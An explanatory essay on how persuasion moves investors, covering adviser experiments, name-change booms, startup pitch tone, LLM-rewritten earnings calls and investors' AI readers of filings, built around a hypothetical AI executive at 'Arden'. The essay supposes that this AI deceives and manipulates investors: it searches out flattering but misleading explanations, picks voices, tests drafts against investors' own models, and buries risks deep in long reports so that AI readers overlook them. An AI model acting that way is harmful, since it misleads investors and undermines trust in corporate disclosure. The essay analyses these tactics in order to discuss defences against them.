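Another test was less favourable to the theory. Barron and Fries showed some investors all three of an adviser's numbers and others only the claim about the current rate. On average, the two groups followed the claim equally closely. The worst explanations left investors about three points further from the claim than no explanation did, while the best ones brought them less than a point closer. Perhaps investors mostly reacted to the claim itself and used the explanation to catch claims that didn't match the record.

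### Disclosure and warnings

Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors from informed advisers, with 90 investors in each group. They told the first group what their advisers stood to gain. They asked investors in the second group to write down their own explanations of the company's record before seeing their advisers' explanations. They hid the record from the third group's advisers, so the advisers couldn't fit a story to it. None of this helped the average investor. The typical error of 15.3 points changed by less than a point in each group, which could easily be chance.

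Disclosure made investors more sceptical and narrowed the gap between those whose advisers wanted high estimates and those whose advisers wanted low ones. But about 30% of the messages from advisers with a conflict of interest were true, and investors couldn't tell which ones. With disclosure, investors' error fell by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied and rose by 2.4 points when the adviser told the truth. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Investors on Arden's call already know that the AI works for Arden. Disclosing this would add little, unless Arden also disclosed that its board had told the system to support the share price.

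In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up with 720 participants in which advisers know no more than investors. It repeats the disclosure test and adds a group that receives stronger warnings. Investors in this group first read a page explaining that advisers with a conflict of interest may bias their messages. Each time they make an estimate, they are also told whether their own adviser has such a conflict and reminded that the adviser has no extra information. The registration does not report whether the warnings worked. The planned sample was large enough to reliably detect a fall of 2.7 points in a persuasive effect of 4.8 points, but a smaller fall could easily go undetected.

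### Stories that survive a correction

In Barron and Fries's game, an explanation organises facts the listener already has. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied stories that arrive as new evidence and then turn out to be irrelevant. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had a positive view of an invented company. With no other information, the best guess was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. In half the cases, the verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's exceptional leaders.

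Participants then learned whether the analyst had been talking about this company or a different one. If it was a different one, their estimates should have returned to 50%. Instead, they stayed 1.3 points from 50% in the direction of the verdict when participants had heard only the verdict, and 4.2 points when it came with a story.

In another experiment, telling participants beforehand that the analyst was discussing a different company didn't help. The story still moved their estimates by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the bare verdict. People also felt more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict. Even those who said they hadn't used the story shifted their estimates by about one point.

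Musolff and colleagues think that a story brings similar companies to mind, which changes the listener's underlying view of the company. When the correction comes, people discard the analyst's verdict but don't return to their original view. In one experiment, participants described the company aloud after the correction. Software that measures emotion in speech rated their voices as more positive after praise than after criticism, and this gap was about twice as large if they had heard a story. Dull stories, about office locations and how the company bills its clients, had no clear effect beyond that of the verdict. This suggests that a story's effect comes from its praise or criticism rather than its amount of detail.

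Half of the 1,500 participants watched an AI-generated animated analyst read the text, and the others read it themselves. The story added 3.5 points on video and 2.4 in writing, but the gap between the two could be due to chance.

All of this happened within minutes, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Still, it suggests that correcting a false claim may not fully undo its effect. If Arden's AI announced the false hardware-store contract with a glowing account of what it would do for sales, and the company withdrew the claim the next day, some of the optimism might remain.

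### What an AI could find by searching

An adviser in Barron and Fries's game could send any of 71,407 messages, each combining one of seven dates with a whole percentage from 0 to 100 for each of the two rates. People had to choose by intuition, but software could score every message almost instantly and find the best-fitting explanation to support any given forecast.

For example, a search can find a pessimistic explanation of the ten-year record. Suppose the company had no chance of success until the end of year two and has had a 32% chance each year since, with some good luck lately. The probability of the ten results is then 0.00106, slightly higher than under a constant 50% chance. So if listeners have only the constant 50% to compare with, a speaker could use the same ten results to justify a forecast of either 32% or 100%.

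Real companies publish far more than ten results. Suppose Arden gave a ten-year record for each of 12 product lines, and every result was a coin flip. About four of the records would appear to contain a break at least as convincing as the one after year seven, and the AI could present the most flattering one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also conclude that more data can help the persuader. They show that a speaker can sometimes win over two listeners with separate private messages when no single public message would persuade both. Arden's AI could do this in its written answers to the pension fund and the growth fund.

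The gain from a better fit is limited, though. Barron and Fries scored each explanation from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible fit to the record. They estimate that raising an explanation's score by 0.1 makes investors about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it over a rival. The people in their experiment were already fairly good at finding explanations that fit, so an AI might not beat them by much in such a simple game. It would have a bigger advantage with records too large for a person to search. Researchers have also tested how well language models persuade people in conversation, where persuasion depends on more than fit.

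Competing explanations restrain the speaker somewhat. When the rival program's explanation fitted the data well, human advisers with a conflict of interest made claims up to five points less extreme. Barron and Fries also found that investors resisted more in rounds where the record itself had several good explanations, with estimates almost five points further from the adviser's claim. An analyst who asks on Arden's call whether higher prices are driving customers away could therefore do some good.

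But the explanation that fits best wins such a contest, and it may not be true. In the ten-year example, the break after year seven fits better than any other message an adviser could send. If the results were coin flips, an analyst who said so would lose the argument. Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect competing speakers to push each other towards explanations that fit the past too well. Those explanations make the data look unsurprising, so listeners may learn very little from the data.

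A sceptical prior is a better defence. Suppose an investor believes, before seeing any results, that such a dramatic change is 100 times less likely than a steady 50%. The change fits the results about 15.5 times better, which brings the odds to 15.5 to 100, or a 13% chance that the change was real. Investors could also be stricter with speakers who have something to gain. For instance, they could ignore any explanation that doesn't fit at least 20 times better than their own, which would rule out the break after year seven. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold with this kind of scepticism. An AI that could guess the threshold might also search for an explanation that just meets it.

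Analysts could make it harder for the AI to cheat by asking, before the next results, how many tools it expects Arden to sell next quarter, and holding it to the answer. If builders really are paying more for better tools, unit sales should soon stop falling even though prices stay high. Without a forecast, if sales fall by another 3%, the AI can go back through the figures and pick a new turning point.

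## Dot-com names and startup pitches: when presentation raised money

In Barron and Fries's experiment, investors played for small bonuses, and their advisers could send only three numbers. Real companies have raised their share prices, and sometimes raised money, by changing things that are even less informative about the business, such as the company's name or the founder's tone of voice. Arden's AI could change these too, without altering any figure or explanation.

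### Adding ".com"

In 1998 and 1999, many small US companies put ".com" in their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 of them. Over the ten days around the announcement of the name change, their abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements don't explain, averaged about 74%.

Companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much from taking a dot-com name as real internet companies did. It is hard to see how investors could have learned so much about future profits from the name alone. Similar gains don't rule out a reaction to news, though, because a company that sold nothing online might have been announcing a bigger change of plan than one that already did.

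Cleaner evidence comes from companies that did nothing to move their share prices. Lamont reports in *Name changes as a bubble symptom* that shares of Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey machinery company with no connection to Greenland, swung on news about the territory in 2025 and 2026.

Companies tend to adopt fashionable names during booms, when shares in the fashionable industry are rising anyway. That could inflate the 74% a little, but whole industries don't normally rise that much in ten days. The 95 announcements also aren't independent tests, because one burst of enthusiasm for internet shares would have lifted many of the companies together.

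Cooper and his co-authors found no sign that the gains from adding ".com" to a company's name faded, but their sample ended before the crash of 2000. Rau reports in *Name Changes* that companies that dropped ".com" after the crash had abnormal returns of about 64% over sixty days.

A higher share price brings a company no cash until it sells new shares, but mutual funds receive investors' money directly. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, found that funds which renamed themselves after a popular investment style had abnormal inflows averaging 28% over the next year, with no improvement in performance. The inflows were similar whether or not the fund's holdings matched its new name.

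### From iced tea to blockchain

In December 2017, during a boom in bitcoin, the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain and said it would move into blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind bitcoin. Its shares rose by more than 380% at one point on the day of the announcement, according to the SEC (2021).

Long Blockchain's press release gave "no assurance" that the company would succeed in developing the technology or make money from it, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) noted. Nasdaq decided in February 2018 to delist the shares for allegedly misleading investors, CoinDesk reported. The company filed its last financial report for the third quarter of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto-Craze Icon Long Blockchain Has Shares Delisted by SEC*, and the SEC revoked its registration in 2021.

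The SEC also brought insider-trading charges over a leak of the plan. It alleged that a broker who had received the draft press release passed the news to a friend. The friend bought 35,000 shares within hours, then sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of over $160,000.

Studies disagree about how long such gains last. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) found that companies adding "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names had positive abnormal returns for two months, but negative ones after five months. *The impact of blockchain related name changes on corporate performance* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2020) instead found a lasting premium, along with lower short-term profits. Its sample had only 31 companies, so a few large gains could have raised the average.

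Companies could get a similar rise in share price without changing their names. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* examined official filings that mentioned vague plans for blockchain. Share prices rose in the first week and lost most of the gain over the next 30 days. According to CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements*, Autore, Clarke and Jiang studied 207 stocks of companies that announced blockchain investments and found a 15% gain, then a 10% reversal within a month. Even a gain that lasts a few weeks gives a company time to sell shares at the higher price.

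AI has prompted another wave of company name changes. Lamont counted 33 on major US exchanges from 2023 to April 2026, and knew of no spectacular share-price jumps until the last two. One of those was Allbirds, a struggling shoe company. Fortune (2026) reported that it announced it would become an AI computing business with $50 million of new financing. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. According to Brown (2026), the price went from about $2 to over $24, then fell below $10 by the end of the month. In *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, Constantin (2026) reported that by June the company had doubled its financing to $100 million but had no customers or data centres.

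The famous cases therefore exaggerate what a new name usually does. They also involve tiny companies. Allbirds gained $126 million in market value, but the same gain would raise Arden's value by only 6.3%.

### How stories spread

In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Shiller argues that popular stories spread through a population like diseases and change how people spend and invest. This would explain why a word can move prices one year and not the next. The stories he describes include slogans and anecdotes as well as explanations of a company's results.

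Shiller borrows a standard model of epidemics. Let *S* be the share of people who haven't yet caught the story and *I* the share who are repeating it. Each day, *I* changes by:

*c* × *S* × *I* − *r* × *I*

*c* measures how easily the story spreads, and *r* measures how quickly people stop repeating it. Suppose 10% of the people repeating a story lose interest each day, so *r* is 0.10. If *c* is 0.09, each of them passes it to an average of 0.9 others before stopping, and the story dies out. If *c* is 0.11, each passes it to an average of 1.1 others at first, and the story eventually reaches about 18% of the population. An AI that made a story only slightly easier to repeat could sometimes greatly increase its reach.

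Much of Shiller's evidence is counts of words and phrases in newspapers and books. These counts often rise and fall in the same pattern as an epidemic. They could look similar if journalists wrote about bitcoin because its price had already risen, so they can't show by themselves that the story moved the price.

### Betting against the story

Many economists would reply that professional investors correct prices that stories push too high. They can sell shares they own or sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Enough short selling pushes the price down.

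But a short seller can be right and still run out of money. Someone who sold borrowed Allbirds shares at $12 on the way up would have had a paper loss of more than $12 a share when the price passed $24, before moving into profit by the end of April. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explained that clients who see losses like these may withdraw their money from a fund, because they can't tell whether its manager is right. Small companies' shares can also be hard to borrow, and nearly all of the 95 dot-com companies traded over the counter, outside the major exchanges.

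Short selling can fail to correct the prices of bigger companies too. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes how the technology company 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public in March 2000. 3Com planned to give its own shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share later that year. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142, but it closed at about $82. Anyone who could short Palm and buy 3Com had an almost certain profit, but there weren't enough Palm shares to borrow.

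Some professional investors don't try to correct inflated prices. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds held large amounts of technology stock during the boom and sold much of it before prices fell. They may have known that the shares were overpriced and expected other investors to keep buying for a while.

### Sixty-eight seconds of video

Startups have no share price for short sellers to correct. *Persuading Investors* (Hu and Ma, 2021), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, studied 1,139 videos that startups made to apply to five US accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. Accelerators give young companies training and a small standard investment, which ranged from $20,000 to $150,000 at these five. Half of the videos were no longer than 68 seconds.

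Hu and Ma used software to score three aspects of each pitch:

- **Face:** One program checked ten frames a second for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust.
- **Voice:** Other programs rated how excited and how positive each speaker sounded, and whether the voice was happy or sad.
- **Words:** A transcript let them count positive and negative words, and words that suggested warmth or ability.

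Hu and Ma combined the results into a single score for positivity. Excitement and positive feeling in the voice affected this score far more than the face or the words did. To check the score, they asked people to pick the more positive video in each of a series of pairs, and these choices matched the software's 89.5% of the time.

The accelerators funded 8.5% of the startups. A startup whose pitch was one standard deviation more positive was 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, a relative increase of about 35%. The accelerators funded 12.3% of startups with pitches in the most positive fifth and 6.1% of those in the least positive fifth. Friendly words raised the chance of funding, while talk about the founders' ability tended to lower it.

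The penalty for a less positive pitch was about nine times larger for all-women teams than for all-men teams. An AI that can choose its own face and voice could exploit such prejudices by presenting itself as the kind of speaker investors judge least harshly.

### Were the cheerful startups better?

Founders with paying customers have good reason to sound cheerful, so the accelerators could have been responding to real quality. But the effect hardly changed when Hu and Ma accounted for founders' education, work history and startup experience. They estimated that even if unmeasured traits mattered twice as much as the measured ones, the effect would still be at least 1.9 points under their main assumptions. It could disappear only if all the traits, measured and unmeasured, also predicted every funding decision perfectly.

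Startup quality also does not easily explain the later results. Among funded startups, those with more positive pitches later hired fewer people, raised less venture capital and were less likely to survive. Hu and Ma think investors apply a lower standard to these startups. Suppose an investor scores startups out of 100, funds those above 60, and unknowingly adds ten points for enthusiasm. Startups with enthusiastic founders then need a true score above only 50, so those that get funded are weaker on average than other funded startups.

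But this comparison could be misleading. The bar determines which startups only just get funding, while Hu and Ma measured the average performance of all the funded startups. If the quiet founders included a few exceptional engineers, their companies could do better on average even if investors held every founder to the same bar.

### Mistaken beliefs or taste

Investors might fund a cheerful founder because they expect the company to succeed, or because they like cheerful people. To separate these motives, Hu and Ma showed 102 Yale business students ten pitches each. The students decided whether to invest in each startup and estimated its chance of success. Their course credit depended partly on how the startups had performed.

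A pitch one standard deviation more positive raised the students' estimate of survival by 2 points, from an average of 31%. Among the real startups that got funding, it went with an 11.7-point *lower* chance of survival. Hu and Ma counted the whole gap of 13.7 points as mistaken belief. Each extra point of expected survival made students about 2.2 points more likely to invest, so the two effects on the chance of investing were:

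Mistaken beliefs: 13.7 × 2.208 ≈ 30.2 points

Taste: 6.7 points

By this measure, mistaken beliefs account for 82% of the bias and taste for 18%. But the split depends heavily on the 11.7 points, which come only from funded startups and so have the same weakness as the earlier comparison. The pitches raised the students' expectations by only 2 points, enough to make them 4.4 points more likely to invest. If only that increase counts as the effect on beliefs, taste accounts for about 60% of the pitch's influence.

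The students also never saw the same founder give the same pitch in two styles, so some of the effect could come from what the founders said.

### What Arden's AI could do with a voice

An AI could easily run the missing test by recording one script in a hundred voices, playing them to different investors and keeping the voice that attracted the most money. It could also skip the investors and use scoring software like Hu and Ma's to choose the most positive version. A human chief executive can rehearse, but can't sound equally enthusiastic in every answer after a bad quarter.

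Analysts might also lose information if executives' voices on earnings calls were replaced with synthetic ones. Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012) found that emotion in executives' voices on these calls carried information about their companies' prospects. A finance chief who sounds nervous may accidentally reveal a problem that a synthetic voice, even a clone of a real executive's, need not reveal.

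The 35% increase in funding doesn't mean Arden's share price would rise 35%. An accelerator makes a yes-or-no decision about a company with almost no history, while Arden has audited accounts and analysts who will question it again next quarter. Michael Cooper, who co-wrote the dot-com study, thought a new name was unlikely to help Facebook because the company was so large and widely followed, according to *Could a new moniker for Facebook help falling stock prices?*, from the David Eccles School of Business.

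A company's size gives less protection against overpricing when investors are excited about a whole industry. Lamont argues that Cisco, a giant maker of network equipment, was overpriced in 1999 because investors overvalued everything connected with the internet. Arden's AI might gain little by renaming the company "Arden AI", but more by persuading investors that power tools are the next great AI industry. Short sellers would then have to bet against every toolmaker.

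## Rewriting company reports for analysts and for software

Hu and Ma could not compare two styles of the same pitch, but an LLM makes this comparison easy for written text. It can produce a confident version and a cautious version of the same remarks in minutes, with every figure unchanged. Arden's AI could write both before an earnings call and deliver whichever seemed more likely to support the share price. To choose well, it would need to predict how analysts would react.

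### Six versions of the same call

In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) built a tool that comes close to this. It uses executives' prepared remarks from 35,203 earnings calls that 5,370 US companies held on their annual results. For each call, Matera took the median one-, two- and three-year-ahead earnings forecasts that analysts issued over the next 15 days.

Matera first trained a model to predict those forecasts. The model used 446 measures of the company, such as items from its accounts and its recent share returns, plus a numerical summary of the remarks. Matera hid every number in the remarks before making it, so the summary reflected only their wording.

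Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, then rewrote the remarks in six ways. It made them more optimistic, more confident, more technical or more specific about the future, or it put more emphasis on the world economy or on risks. A second copy of Llama 3 checked whether each rewrite had kept the numbers and clearly changed the tone, and Matera threw out the failures. Finally, the trained model made a new prediction from the rewritten remarks and the company's unchanged figures:

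Effect = prediction (figures, rewritten remarks) − prediction (figures, original remarks)

Matera trained a second model in the same way to predict the earnings companies later reported. Rewording an old call can't change those earnings, but the model estimates what earnings have usually followed calls worded like the rewrite, which shows whether analysts react too much or too little.

Matera's introduction gives these average effects, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the share price:

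| Rewrite | Analysts' forecasts | Later earnings |
|---|---|---|
| More optimistic | +34.88 | +25.76 |
| More confident | +6.09 | +25.76 |
| More specific about the future | +10.84 | +19.43 |
| More about the world economy | +10.84 | −19.43 |
| More about risks | −9.22 | −41.09 |

At Arden's share price of $20, the optimistic rewrite would raise analysts' forecasts of annual earnings by about 7 cents a share, although earnings after calls worded that way have been only about 5 cents higher. Talking more about risks would lower forecasts by less than 2 cents, but earnings after calls that did so have tended to be about 8 cents lower. If investors treated the extra 7 cents as permanent, the share price would rise by 70 cents and the company's market value by $70 million.

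Some of the numbers in the table are probably wrong. The values 25.76 and 10.84 each appear twice, and 19.43 appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Matera later describes the effects of discussing the world economy as moderately positive, which doesn't fit the minus sign. The safest findings are that analysts overreact to optimism and underreact to risk, since Matera repeats both in the abstract and the conclusion.

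No real analyst read the rewritten calls. The model was trained on real calls, and some executives may have sounded cheerful because orders were strong. If analysts had heard about the orders elsewhere, the model could attribute their response to the cheerful wording instead of the orders. Llama's prose may also differ from executives' normal speech in ways unrelated to optimism or risk. A neutral paraphrase of each call would have helped measure this difference, but none of the six rewrites was neutral.

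Some of the rewrites also changed the facts. In one of Matera's examples, an executive says that the quarter was "in line with our expectations", and the optimistic version calls it "excellent, surpassing expectations". In another, a product that was still early in its rollout becomes one that is "already exceeding expectations". The numbers haven't changed, but both statements would now be false. Some of the measured effect of optimism may therefore come from false claims. The examples also show how Arden's AI, if told only to sound positive, could go from giving a one-sided explanation to stating something false.

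Wording also matters much less than results. The 446 measures alone explained 68.5% of the variation in analysts' one-year forecasts, and adding the remarks raised this to 69.4%.

### Tone that the results don't justify

A cheerful press release can be accurate if the company has had a good year. In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) therefore tried to separate the tone that a company's results justify from the rest. They estimated how positive a press release would normally be for a company with the same performance, risk and complexity, and called the difference between this estimate and the actual tone "abnormal tone".

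Suppose Arden's press release has 1,000 words, of which 25 are positive and 10 are negative. Its tone is (25 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 1.5%. If companies with similar results usually have a tone of 0.9%, Arden's abnormal tone is 0.6 percentage points, equal to about six extra positive words.

This is only a residual, the part of the tone that the estimate can't explain, so it doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. But Huang and her co-authors found that abnormally positive press releases preceded lower earnings and weaker cash flows. If executives had sounded unusually positive because they knew about good news that wasn't in the figures yet, earnings should have turned out better. Share prices rose at first, then tended to fall over the next two quarters.

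The timing is also suspicious. Abnormal tone was higher at companies that had barely met an earnings target and at those selling new shares or making acquisitions, when a high share price is useful. It was lower around stock option grants to executives, who benefit if the share price is low on the day of the grant.

Matera finds that more optimistic wording precedes better earnings, while Huang and colleagues find that it precedes worse ones, even though both studies account for a company's figures. The results may differ because one study used spoken remarks and the other press releases, or because they measured tone differently. In both studies, the first reaction to positive wording is too strong, so an investor would have reason to discount such wording whichever result is right.

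### Writing for software that counts words

Many funds have software that reads company filings before any person does. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) looks at whether companies write differently because of it.

The researchers measured machine readership using the SEC's logs of company filing downloads. They counted an internet address as a machine if it belonged to a known web crawler or downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Among large institutional investors, the heaviest downloaders were the hedge funds Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

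A download doesn't prove that software analysed the file, but investors also traded faster on filings from companies with many machine downloads. Cao and colleagues timed the first trade after each filing, counting only trades that would have been profitable at the price 15 minutes later. That trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner for companies whose machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, or about six times as many.

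Cao and colleagues tested whether companies were writing for these readers by using a change in how software measures tone. Researchers and investment firms had long counted negative words with a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, which classes words like "liability" as negative. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of negative words made for financial documents, and it became the standard for software. If companies were writing for software, companies with many machine readers should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not words on the old one.

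After 2011, companies with many machine readers did use fewer words from the new list than companies with few, though the two groups had followed similar trends until then. A company with six times as many machine downloads as another used about one fewer of these words per 1,000 words of text, a fall of 5% or 6% from the average of 16. Use of the Harvard list's negative words did not fall.

A difference of one word in 1,000 would hardly change a person's impression of a report, but it has more effect when a program ranks thousands of companies by their word counts. Half of all filings contain between 12 and 20 of the listed words per 1,000, so using one fewer per 1,000 moves a typical company past roughly 6% of the others.

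The break in 2011 is less sharp than it looks, because Loughran and McDonald had posted a draft online in 2009. Still, it's hard to think of another reason why companies with many machine readers would start avoiding the words on one list and not the other.

Cao and colleagues also list the words that companies dropped most, including "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement", which each became 10% to 35% less common after 2011. The list is weaker evidence because it compares all companies in two periods, and the earlier one included the financial crisis, when more companies had declines to report.

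Executives may also have adjusted their voices. At companies with six times as many machine downloads, they sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive on earnings calls, according to emotion-scoring software. Some changes for machine readers were harmless, such as formatting tables so that software can easily extract them.

A word counter is easy to evade. If Arden writes "sales were 3% lower" instead of "sales declined 3%", the meaning stays the same, but the counter no longer finds the listed word. An LLM would interpret both sentences correctly, but it has other weaknesses.

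### How language models read a long report

In May 2026 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US auditors of public companies, surveyed 100 investors who each managed at least $500 million. About 60% always or often used AI to analyse transcripts of earnings calls, and 41% used it that often on company filings (Dunshee, *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures*, 2026). Only 33% mostly or completely trusted the results (Center for Audit Quality, *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process*, 2026). With 100 respondents, each figure could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

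Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) covered another survey, by the communications firm Brunswick Group, in which 46% of institutional investors said they had become more likely to skip earnings calls and review AI summaries instead. Many of Arden's investors would then know what its AI said only through another AI's summary.

Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has his students try to make an AI model judge a company's annual report more favourably by moving paragraphs and sections around, without rewriting anything. This works because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). The article doesn't quantify the effect. It also reports that some companies already draft filings so that AI models are more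 likely to miss or play down bad news, but it doesn't name them.

Liu and Liu (2026) found in *Reading Is Not Using* that a company may not need to move the bad news, because a long document can hide it. For each of 12 US companies, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large legal settlement, and added it to text from the company's filing. They then asked a model for an investment judgment and compared it with the model's judgments when a neutral paragraph of the same length replaced the one about the risk.

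In a 2,000-token document, or roughly 1,500 words, the risk raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. Liu and Liu then added unrelated text around the risk. Once the document reached somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect was too small to distinguish from that of a neutral paragraph. But when they asked the model directly about the risk in a 128,000-token document, it gave the right facts for all 12 companies.

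The same pattern appeared with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports. More capable models did better, though not perfectly. The largest open-weight model (which anyone can download) still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, while a more capable commercial model's response fell by about half.

This makes the problem easy to miss. A fund manager might test an AI tool by asking it about a settlement deep in Arden's annual report. The tool would quote the exact amount, so the manager would reasonably assume that the tool's recommendation took the settlement into account.

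The finding also bears on a dispute over the length of company reports. SEC chairman Paul Atkins is considering cuts to required disclosures about executive pay and risks. Levy told Bloomberg that AI makes the push for shorter documents increasingly irrelevant, since software can read long ones. Liu and Liu's results suggest that length still matters, because unrelated text weakened the models' response to a risk they could find. That supports cutting the boilerplate around the risks, but not the risk disclosures themselves, because the models need that information.

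### Testing drafts on the investors' own models

Investors often use general AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a company can use the same tools. Arden's AI could write 100 versions of the results announcement, use the same models to rate how attractive each version makes the shares look, and publish the one rated highest. It could also write variations on that version and test them first.

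Skyfall's Steve does something similar with its emails to customers, but it has to send them and wait for a response. Arden's AI could run its tests in private before any investor saw the text. This is plausible, since Cao and colleagues mention early reports of investor-relations departments running drafts through algorithms, and Matera recommends the rewriting method to managers who want to anticipate the market's reaction.

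Suppose the 100 drafts all contain the same facts. A perfect reader would give them the same score, but a real model's scores vary with the wording. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 4, the best draft will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

60 + 2.5 × 4 = 70

Arden has gained 10 points without any improvement in its business. With 1,000 drafts, the best would score about 73, so the gains from writing more drafts shrink quickly. In practice the AI might do better by learning from each round what the model scores highly.

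Investors would eventually notice that every company's announcement scored 70 and come to expect that score. A company that published its first draft and scored 60 would then look weak, so it would have to test drafts too. Stein's managers keep inflating profits for the same reason. Investors would also learn less about each company from its score, because part of every score would depend on how hard the company had searched for a high-scoring draft.

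Cao and colleagues could detect the change in companies' wording because Loughran and McDonald had published their list on a known date. An AI executive can learn which wording a model rates highly by testing drafts on it, without any published list. Researchers would then find it harder to compare reports from before and after the change.

### What investors can do about it

Using several models should help, as long as the company doesn't know which ones. Suppose Arden picks its best draft using one model, and a fund uses another whose reactions to wording have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's. The draft's expected advantage falls from 10 points on Arden's model to 6 on the fund's. If the two models' reactions were uncorrelated, it would fall to zero.

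Averaging many models' scores helps less if Arden has the same list of models. With five models whose scores all correlate at 0.6, Arden could choose the draft with the highest average score and still expect an advantage of about 8 points. Several models can also share a weakness. Liu and Liu found that three independently trained model families had the same gap between finding a risk and using it.

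An investor could counter a carefully chosen order by shuffling the report's sections several times and averaging the model's judgments, so that the company's order would no longer matter. In Levy's class, a second group of students tries to undo the bias the first group introduced, but Bloomberg doesn't say how well they do. Shuffling wouldn't fix the problem that Liu and Liu found, because it doesn't shorten the report.

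They tested several remedies, and some obvious ones failed. Letting the model reason for longer didn't restore the risk's influence. Splitting the report into chunks and summarising each one was worse, because the summaries left out the risk, and its influence disappeared even in short documents. Repeating the paragraph word for word near the end did little.

A much better method was to extract the important facts about the risk, structure them, and put them just before the request for a judgment. In documents of 128,000 tokens, the risk then raised the probability of a sell recommendation by 8.5 points, and the model responded in the right direction for all 12 companies. This is more than twice the original effect in the short document, so the model may be giving the risk too much weight. The investor also has to know what to extract. A fund that always extracts the change in units sold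 would give the model Arden's 3% fall, however little the AI executive had said about it.

In the Center for Audit Quality's survey, 48% of investors also use AI to look for inconsistencies between a company's words and its figures. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on management's discussion of results in 45,964 quarterly reports. The models scored each report, and the researchers compared the scores with how the shares performed against the market that day. They then added figures showing how each company ranked against others that filed on the same date.

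The extra figures improved the average correlation between the models' ranking and the market's by only 0.009. For one of the better models, Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.071 to 0.076, where 1 is a perfect match. The figures could still reverse the model's assessment of an individual report. All 13 models are fairly small and older than the best ones that funds can now buy. The test also measures resistance to spin imperfectly, because a flattering report might have misled investors that day too.

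Matera's results give better evidence for relying on figures. A model that used only the company's figures had squared errors 30% smaller than those of analysts' three-year earnings forecasts. Adding executives' remarks from calls increased the reduction to 32%. For one-year forecasts, the reductions were 6% and 8%. At both horizons, an investor who skipped the calls and used only the figures would have lost very little accuracy.

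Figures can't always show whether a claim is true, though. Arden's sales fit both the claim that builders want better tools and the suspicion that high prices are driving them away, so a model that checks the claim against the accounts will find nothing wrong.

Investors could also compare the tone of a company's press release and its earnings call. Tabatabaei found in *Mixed Messages* that share prices tended to drift down after results when the two didn't match. Software could easily flag such mismatches. But at Arden, the same AI writes the press release and speaks on the call, so it could keep the tone consistent.

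## Customers Bancorp's cloned chief executive and AI-drafted reports

Some listed companies already let AI write or speak for them. The best-known case is Customers Bancorp, the parent of a Pennsylvania bank with $25.9 billion in assets.

On the morning of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, who had become chief executive of Customers Bancorp in January, delivered his prepared remarks on the bank's first-quarter earnings call. Analysts thought they were hearing Sidhu himself as the voice described growth in loans and deposits and called AI "the biggest opportunity in a generation" for a bank like his. Burleigh (2026) reported in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead* that Sidhu revealed about half an hour into the call that the remarks were "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me".

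### Who wrote, spoke and answered

Sidhu's statement covers only the delivery of the script. Bank staff may have written it, or a chatbot may have drafted it. Press coverage of the call doesn't name a writer.

The clone probably spoke for less than the full half-hour, because the finance chief, Mark McCollom, gave his part of the presentation live. After the revelation he stressed that this "was me the whole time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026). MarketBeat's *Customers Bancorp Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that McCollom also reaffirmed the bank's guidance for the year, including growth of 7% to 11% in net interest income, so the formal forecast came from a person rather than the clone.

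People also answered the questions. Quartz (2026) reports that the revelation came near the end of the session, but at least some questions must have followed it, because the analyst Kelly Motta said she was "still recovering from the shock" before asking what AI would do for the bank's revenue. Sidhu hoped to have results to show by the end of the year, "definitely into 2027".

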